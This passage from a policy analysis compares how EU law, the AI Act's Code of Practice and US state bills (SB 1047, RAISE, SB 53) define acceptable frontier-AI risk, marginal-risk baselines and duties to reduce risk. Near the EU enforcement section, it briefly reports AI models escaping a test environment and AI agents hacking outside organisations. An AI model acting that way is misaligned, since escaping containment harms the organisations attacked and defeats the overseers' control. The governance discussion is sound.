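Frontier developers have mostly adopted neither ALARP nor an explicit limit on harm. In their 2026 review of unsolved problems, Ziosi and colleagues report that companies usually use capability thresholds to decide what is acceptable. Capabilities are easier to measure than the probability of harm.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that this substitution makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because nobody has tied them to a concrete accident. Test scores also provide little information about some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights.

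Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a baseline situation. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this generally sensible, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, which makes their absolute probability hard to estimate, while a comparison can still be informative. The Frontier Model Forum likewise regards safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

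### How the baseline changes the verdict

A developer can compare its model with human performance, the world at some earlier date, its own previous model or a competitor's model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company will not release a model that adds more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and that the chance would be 2.5% with its new model on the market.

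| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Increase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before modern AI | 1.0% | 1.5 points | Too dangerous |
| The world with the company's previous model | 1.8% | 0.7 points | Too dangerous |
| The world with a rival's similar new model | 2.4% | 0.1 points | Acceptable |

The model and the attackers are the same in every row. The verdict can even depend on who releases first. Without the rival's model, the company's model would have added 0.7 points and failed, but the same model passes if the company waits for a competitor to release first.

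A company deciding whether to release a model can use the last row, which shows how much difference the release would make. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends this comparison for models that anyone can download, arguing that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But the public faces a 2.5% chance of an attack whichever row the company chooses, and judging whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous requires the first row.

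Readers of a company's report often cannot tell which baseline the company used. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline included existing AI models. Behrens and Özcan had earlier noted that Amazon reported no significant risk relative to a baseline it did not clearly define.

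Williams and colleagues worry most about developers comparing themselves with competitors. A company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. The argument for allowing this is that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so strict safeguards would cost money without making anyone much safer. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to such comparisons explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

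That argument fails if the harm grows with the number of users, as it probably does when a chatbot worsens people's mental health. It also fails if an attacker can combine two models to do something neither could do alone. The argument also requires the company to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, and it would know less about a competitor's model.

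The Berkeley paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that standards could then erode gradually. They could also erode suddenly, if one careless release gave several companies a reason to relax their standards at the same time.

Baselines used in other industries carry less of this danger. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This baseline becomes stricter as technology improves, instead of more lenient as it would if the least careful competitor set it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

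An ALARP duty alone would not remove the problem, because a safeguard's benefit is also the difference between the harm expected with it and without it. Suppose a filter would stop 1,000 attackers a year, but 900 of them would switch to a rival's unfiltered model and do just as much harm. The filter would then prevent a tenth of the harm it would without the rival, and the most the duty could require the company to spend on it would also fall to a tenth.

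HSE's structure offers some protection against this reasoning. Its upper limit applies to the whole risk from a plant, however dangerous the plant next door is, and an employer cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to justify ignoring established good practice. Frontier AI has neither an agreed upper limit nor much recognised good practice. A regulator could restore most of the filter's value by imposing the same duty on the rival, if the rival was within its jurisdiction.

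## Acceptable risk and the state of the art in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds any company that supplies AI to the European market, wherever the company is based, so competing developers face the same duties there. Article 9 governs the risk from "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 governs the risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Neither article uses "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), although two legal scholars suggested it for Article 9 during negotiations over the Act.

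### Acceptable residual risk under Article 9

The Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few, such as manipulative systems, and places light transparency rules on others. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems in fields such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must identify the system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them and adopt measures against them throughout the system's life.

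Paragraph 5 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* sets two conditions for those measures. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development.

A provider therefore fails to meet Article 9 if the remaining risk is unacceptable, even after every feasible design change, and can also fail by leaving out a feasible improvement when the risk is already acceptable. This structure resembles HSE's bands, which combine an upper limit on risk with a duty to reduce it further below that limit. But Article 9 does not set an acceptable level of risk, specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable, or make the role of cost clear.

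### The argument over "as far as possible"

The dispute about cost began with the Commission's first draft, in April 2021, which required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this standard was unworkable. A provider that took the words literally would never finish, because it could always add another safeguard.

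They expected a strict interpretation because of what had happened with medical devices. The AI draft closely followed the EU's medical device rules but left out their definition of "as far as possible," which means reducing risk without harming the balance between benefit and risk. Under that definition, for example, a manufacturer does not have to weaken an electrosurgical tool until it no longer works.

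The Commission had already rejected ALARP for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The standard's European version was then changed to require manufacturers to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. One trade article advised companies that wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

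Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that companies will weigh costs whatever the rule is, and that banning this encourages them to hide it. Their evidence is a paper from the certifiers' group and a few trade articles. It shows confusion about the rule, but it doesn't show how many manufacturers concealed their calculations.

Manufacturers came to cite "state of the art" safeguards as evidence that they had reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino predicted that the same would happen with AI. In a 2022 request for technical standards, the Commission defined the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability" based on consolidated findings, which need not include experimental research. For medical devices, the term had come to mean something close to current good practice in the industry.

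That benchmark can weaken if the leading companies relax their practices. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino attribute to competition with OpenAI. They also doubt that technical standards bodies should decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, because industry insiders dominate these bodies and few of them have experience with human rights.

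Their alternative is reasonableness, which courts use in negligence cases. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and their effect on the activity's usefulness. A provider could refuse an expensive measure that achieves very little. But reasonableness can also be stricter than "as far as possible", because a system may be too dangerous for the benefits it offers even with every available safeguard.

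Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge a strong objection to their view, which is that commercial providers would be the ones weighing safety against cost, and they profit from resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They answer that the comparison should be weighted towards safety, and that regulators and affected people should help decide what risk is acceptable.

ALARP's gross-disproportion test would provide that weighting. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think it suits a technology with unlikely but very grave harms, because the permitted disproportion can grow with the risk. They mainly supported the European Parliament's amendments, but suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" if the Parliament and the Commission could not agree. They were writing about high-risk systems in general, not specifically about frontier models.

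### How the wording changed

| Text | What it required |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Reduce risks "as far as possible", until the remaining risk is judged acceptable |
| Council of the EU, 2022 | Manage only the risks most likely to occur, and only those a provider can reasonably mitigate through design or information |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", until the remaining risk is "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and weigh measures against the system's benefits |
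| Final Act | Reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but only for risks a provider can reasonably mitigate |

Legislators took the feasibility test from the Parliament and the limit to risks that can reasonably be mitigated from the Council. They did not adopt ALARP, and they left out the Parliament's word "reasonably" before "judged", its explicit weighing of measures against benefits, and its provision for involving outside experts and stakeholders in these decisions.

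An invented example shows why the wording matters. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year, and a regulator values preventing each wrongful rejection at €10,000. The provider could make three changes to its design:

| Measure | Cost a year | Wrongful rejections prevented | Cost of each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training data | €200,000 | 900 | about €220 |
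| A second model to check borderline cases | €2 million | 50 | €40,000 |
| Several independent systems that must agree | €40 million | 10 | €4 million |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports only the better data. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 would also require the second model, because the provider would have to spend up to €100,000 for each wrongful rejection prevented. "As far as possible", in the strict sense once applied to medical devices, would require all three measures.

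The final text also seems to require all three measures, because each is technically feasible. The article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate, but this limit does not clearly exempt any of the three, since it applies to risks and not to individual measures. Better data can reasonably mitigate the risk of wrongful rejection, so the article covers that risk and the provider must reduce it as far as is feasible.

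To refuse the €40 million system, the provider would have to rely on broader phrases elsewhere in Article 9, which calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. These phrases leave room for proportionality but do not specify how much cost is too much. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using ALARP, along with precaution and proportionality, to interpret the Act's ideas of acceptable residual risk and the state of the art. Courts and regulators are free to reject this scholarly proposal.

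They will not face the question soon, because legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk AI. Those for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### General-purpose models under Articles 55 and 56

Article 9 applies to particular uses of AI, so it does not address the danger that someone will use a general-purpose model to build a weapon. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

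*Article 55* requires providers of these models to test them using methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. But it does not specify how far providers must mitigate systemic risks, and it has no equivalent of Article 9(5)'s conditions on acceptable residual risk and technical feasibility.

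Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice, whose measures must be proportionate to the risks. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the resulting Code as a way to help companies comply while other bodies develop technical standards. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups named in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, and Marta Ziosi, who later led the review of open problems in frontier AI risk management.

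### How the Code defines acceptable risk

Companies that sign the chapter commit to writing a safety framework that sets out their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria". They must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes.

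A provider divides each of the four risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, although the provider can add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one.

The provider must then justify how these tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall systemic risk from the model, is acceptable. This goes further than the Seoul commitments because the provider must defend its justification to a regulator. But the Code sets no maximum probability of harm. Providers must estimate probability and severity, but they can use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

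METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security able to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would need to check the identity of anyone using its advanced hacking abilities.

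METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient and says it does not believe the example reduces risk to an acceptable level. A framework can therefore have the kinds of tiers, tests and safeguards the Code describes without showing that the remaining risk is low enough.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, improvements after testing, and safeguards that users bypass. Suppose a provider using METR's tier finds that its model can solve six-hour problems. If the tests could understate its ability by a third, the true figure might be nine hours, so the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not set its size.

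If the risk is not acceptable, or soon will not be, the provider must act before it proceeds with development, release or use. It can withhold the model, restrict access or withdraw a model already on sale, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The Code makes no exception for a model with large benefits or for very expensive safeguards.

### Comparisons with other models

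The Code allows some comparisons with existing models, but it restricts the kind that worried Williams and colleagues, in which a developer relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has done so. A provider can do less for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which must score no higher than a reference model on relevant tests and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison, which it normally will for its own models but not for a competitor's closed model.

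A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is the weak point, because a new model could be judged against an old one that has an undetected problem.

The security rules are more permissive. Under the Code, a provider need not protect a model from theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But when one company releases a powerful model for download, the security commitment stops applying to every less capable model, including those of its competitors.

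### The state of the art as a yardstick

The Code gives "state of the art" a more demanding meaning than the Commission's 2022 request for standards did. The Code defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

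This definition reduces the danger that companies will lower the standard together. If every developer stopped using a valuable test, the test might no longer count as accepted practice, but it could still be at the forefront of research. METR interprets the commitment to a state-of-the-art framework as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice.

Under the Code, a method can become relevant before most of the industry has accepted it. Providers are therefore less certain than British employers about what the regulator will expect, because HSE enforces a new practice only after recognising it. The Code reduces this burden slightly by allowing other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

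The state-of-the-art standard applies most clearly to how providers measure risk. Their frameworks, model tests, risk models and risk estimates must be state of the art. Their safeguards must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. An introductory recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

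A company could therefore use the best available tests, find that its risk is within its own limit, and have no clear duty to use the best available safeguards.

### Proportionality without a cost test

The Code's principle of proportionality links the depth of a provider's assessment, and the detail of its reports, to the size of the risk. Unlike the British test, it does not compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm the safeguard would prevent, and it has no standard of gross disproportion.

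If the provider judges a risk unacceptable, the Code is therefore stricter than the gross-disproportion test, because the provider cannot go ahead however expensive it would be to reduce the risk. In that case the Code works more like HSE's upper limit. If the risk is acceptable, the Code is weaker than ALARP, as the Seoul commitments are, because the Code's safeguards are meant to bring risk down to an acceptable level.

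Article 9 goes further than the Code here because it requires companies to reduce risk where feasible, as well as to reach an acceptable level of risk. As the rules are written, a company that sells hiring software will have a clearer duty to keep reducing risk than a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, might close this gap by relying on Article 55 itself. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and Article 55 does not state how far developers must go to "mitigate" systemic risk. The Office could therefore argue that a developer that ignored a cheap and effective safeguard had failed to mitigate a risk. The developer would probably reply that it had followed a code the Commission had found adequate.

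The Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but it does not allow them a higher level of risk.

### Who judges compliance

The provider writes the criteria, tests the model and makes the first decision on whether the risk is acceptable. It must then give the AI Office a report with a detailed justification, the safety margins it used and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The Code also requires outside evaluators for many models, but they do not make the final decision.

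Providers must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, though they can sometimes take up to 15 more working days if they are acting in good faith and have sent an interim version. Unlike British nuclear operators, they do not need the regulator's approval before they go ahead.

Providers must keep records of their key decisions and explain why they chose a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method. These records would help an inspector, but they need not list the safeguards a provider rejected or what those would have cost. If the AI Office wanted to apply something like ALARP, it would have to ask for that information separately. Providers publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

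### Which companies signed

Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show the Commission other adequate means of complying with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that sign can demonstrate compliance more easily, but they lose this benefit for any chapter they leave out.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so fewer than 21 companies have to apply its risk criteria.

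xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must find other ways to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. So it accepted the chapter under which a company may have to withhold a model, while declining the two that deal with documentation and copyright.

Meta did not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He objected to the Code as a whole, without singling out its criteria for acceptable risk. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model the article covers.

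### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

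The Office has far fewer people than its powers might suggest. Its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office can also draw on complaints from the public and from companies that build on these models, and on a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A more difficult case had already arisen in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned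 of the incident from a company blog post. Under the Code, a signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and Commission guidelines quoted by METR treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. Both support applying the Act before release. The argument is weaker for a research model that its developer never intends to sell, because the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market.

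## Reasonable care and unreasonable risk in US state bills

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so its main rules for frontier AI come from the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard in negligence law, and barred them from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar prohibition in 2025. Neither bill mentioned reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). California's governor vetoed the first bill, and New York's legislators rewrote theirs after it passed. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

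### How negligence law weighs a precaution

A person is negligent who harms someone by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. American lawyers often explain this standard with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if

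B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a developer could halve a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack by monitoring its users more closely. The expected saving is 0.5% of $500 million, or $2.5 million a year. Under the Hand formula, which weighs cost and benefit evenly, the developer is negligent if it refuses monitoring that costs $2 million a year, but not if the monitoring costs $3 million. The British ALARP test is weighted towards safety, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer might have to spend up to $25 million a year.

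The burden of proof also differs. In an American negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant was careless, the reverse of the rule in *Edwards*. This matters a great deal for frontier AI because the probabilities are so uncertain that whoever has the burden of proof will often fail to meet it.

Courts rarely do the arithmetic. A jury usually decides what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the customs of the industry are important evidence. But custom is not a complete defence, as Kierans and colleagues point out with *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which could have picked up the storm warnings. Tug owners did not commonly supply receivers, but the court held the tugs' owner responsible because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could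 have saved.

If every frontier developer omitted a cheap and effective safeguard, a US court could still find all of them careless. British inspectors, by contrast, wait for official recognition of a new practice before requiring it. However, developers in the US may learn what a court requires only after someone has been harmed.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million, and expensive modifications of them. It concerned "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least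 $500 million of damage. These also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious enough crime for a person.

Legislators changed the standard of safety several times.

| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Early draft | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, if it wanted an exemption from the main duties |
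| Revised draft | "Provide reasonable assurance" of the same thing |
| June 2024 | Write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk |

The California Legislature published the early wording in a marked-up draft. The exemption disappeared in June, when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2024) proposed amendments that applied the duties to every covered model.

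The change in August, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", mattered most. Reasonable assurance was closer to a safety case than reasonable care was, because it required a developer to have good grounds for believing that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk. A developer can take reasonable care by doing everything a careful company would do and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

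Opponents had said that the earlier standard, reasonable assurance, required developers to prove that no use of a model could ever cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill said reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It suggests that the misreading helped to get the standard removed. It also argues that the change to reasonable care probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied that standard for centuries.

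### What the developers asked for

Anthropic had the clearest influence on the bill. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of another Assembly committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It objected that the state could sue a company whose testing fell short of "reasonable assurance" even if nobody had been harmed. The company argued that this might make sense in a mature industry, but that AI safety had no settled best practices and regulators could easily require the wrong measures. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old, and it had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

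Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety protocol but letting them decide what was in it. The state would act before any harm only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company whose poor protocol had contributed to the catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused its model.

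Developers had reason to resist that last point, since courts would not normally blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops. Anthropic answered that a laptop maker cannot realistically prevent such misuse, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

Liability is a weak incentive to prevent the largest disasters because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society, but a company with $50 billion of assets would lose at most $50 billion, so liability alone gives it no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on the safeguard. Nuclear power has the same problem, since an accident could cause more damage than the industry has to pay for. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps what the industry must pay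 for a radiological accident.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also raised concerns about the bill, though their best-known objections were not to the phrase "reasonable care". OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that Congress, not individual states, should regulate the risks of frontier AI. Meta objected to holding developers responsible for what others do with models released for download. Reasonable care could be a demanding standard for such releases. Brookings reports that people could remove the safeguards from the leading downloadable models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model for download.

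In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance", made the quality of the protocol relevant to reasonable care, dropped plans for a new Frontier Model Division and limited the penalties available before any harm occurred. They did not accept everything Anthropic wanted. Cloud companies still had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and developers still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than the 15 days Anthropic had requested.

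Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the version it had proposed and the original. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It approved of tying developers' liability to the quality of their protocols, which it expected to encourage effective safeguards across the industry.

### What the final bill required

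Under the final text, a developer had to protect a model against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a safety protocol before training began. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards.

A separate clause barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause also barred the developer from using such a model internally, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Because the test was the level of risk, a developer could take every sensible precaution and still have to withhold the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

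The bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or set a probability threshold for it. A court would probably have compared the danger with the benefits of releasing the model and the cost of further safeguards, much as in a negligence case. That test is more flexible than a fixed limit, but a developer about to release a model could not have known exactly how much risk the bill allowed.

Four considerations would have helped a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

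- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of companies with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

The comparison with other companies gave industry practice some weight, but the bill said none of the four factors was conclusive. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally lax. None of the factors mentioned cost, although cost is part of the ordinary meaning of reasonable care.

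The bill also addressed a worry of Williams and colleagues, that developers would use a rival's release of a similar model as an excuse. Harm did not count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook or on a public website. This exemption did not extend to information available only from other covered models, including those of competitors.

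### Auditors and the Attorney General

Under the June version, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model from 2028 onward, similar to the permission a British nuclear operator needs. The final version required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would report any breaches and recommend improvements, but a developer could release a model without a certificate, and Anthropic understood that a developer could decline the recommendations.

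The developer was the first to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Within 30 days of release, it had to send the Attorney General, California's chief law officer, a signed statement that included an assessment of how its protocol might be insufficient. The Attorney General could then sue, and a court would decide whether the risk was unreasonable.

Brookings says the August amendments significantly weakened the bill by allowing the Attorney General to sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The final text was somewhat stronger than Brookings describes. It restricted the largest civil penalties to violations that caused harm or theft or created an imminent threat to public safety, but it let the Attorney General seek an injunction over any violation. Anthropic complained in its August letter that this power applied before any harm occurred.

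The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The state could also recover damages. A cyberattack counted as a critical harm if it caused at least $500 million of damage. A $10 million penalty would have been small by comparison, so most of the deterrence would have come from damages and the threat of an injunction.

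### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his call for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

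These objections concern the bill's scope and would apply equally to a bill based on ALARP or a numerical limit. The objection about size has some merit, since training costs are a poor guide to danger. The objection about settings is weaker for the harms in this bill, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous wherever people can use it, and the developer is best placed to install safeguards.

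After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. State legislators moved from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy think tank. Its examples were SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and a bill in Michigan.

### New York's bar on release

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill still prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It kept SB 1047's bar on release but not its annual audits, and the meaning of "unreasonable" was just as unclear.

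Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and they had passed the amendments by April 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links to the firm's note on how New York amended the act "to align more closely" with other rules.

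The bar on release appears to have been dropped. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A Carnegie report from November 2026 counts New York's law among those inspired by SB 53, which has no such bar.

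| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| Standard for safeguards | Reasonable care | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | The company's own framework |
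| Bar on release | If the risk is unreasonable | If the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. The bill's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

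Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it follows national standards and best practices, decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and applies safeguards. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, the framework must also cover how the company uses outside assessors and reviews safeguards before deploying a model. The company must follow its framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

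The developer also has to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic asked for in 2024. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law every year. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General write rules on key definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that legislators removed that power.

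SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, far less than the EU can impose on a large developer under the AI Act. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called SB 53 "a step forward" but wanted stronger minimum risk thresholds and technically robust outside evaluations, according to Fortune (2025). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, complained instead that the law might squeeze out startups.

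The state also has no regular way to find out whether companies are complying. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### What is left of a duty to reduce risk

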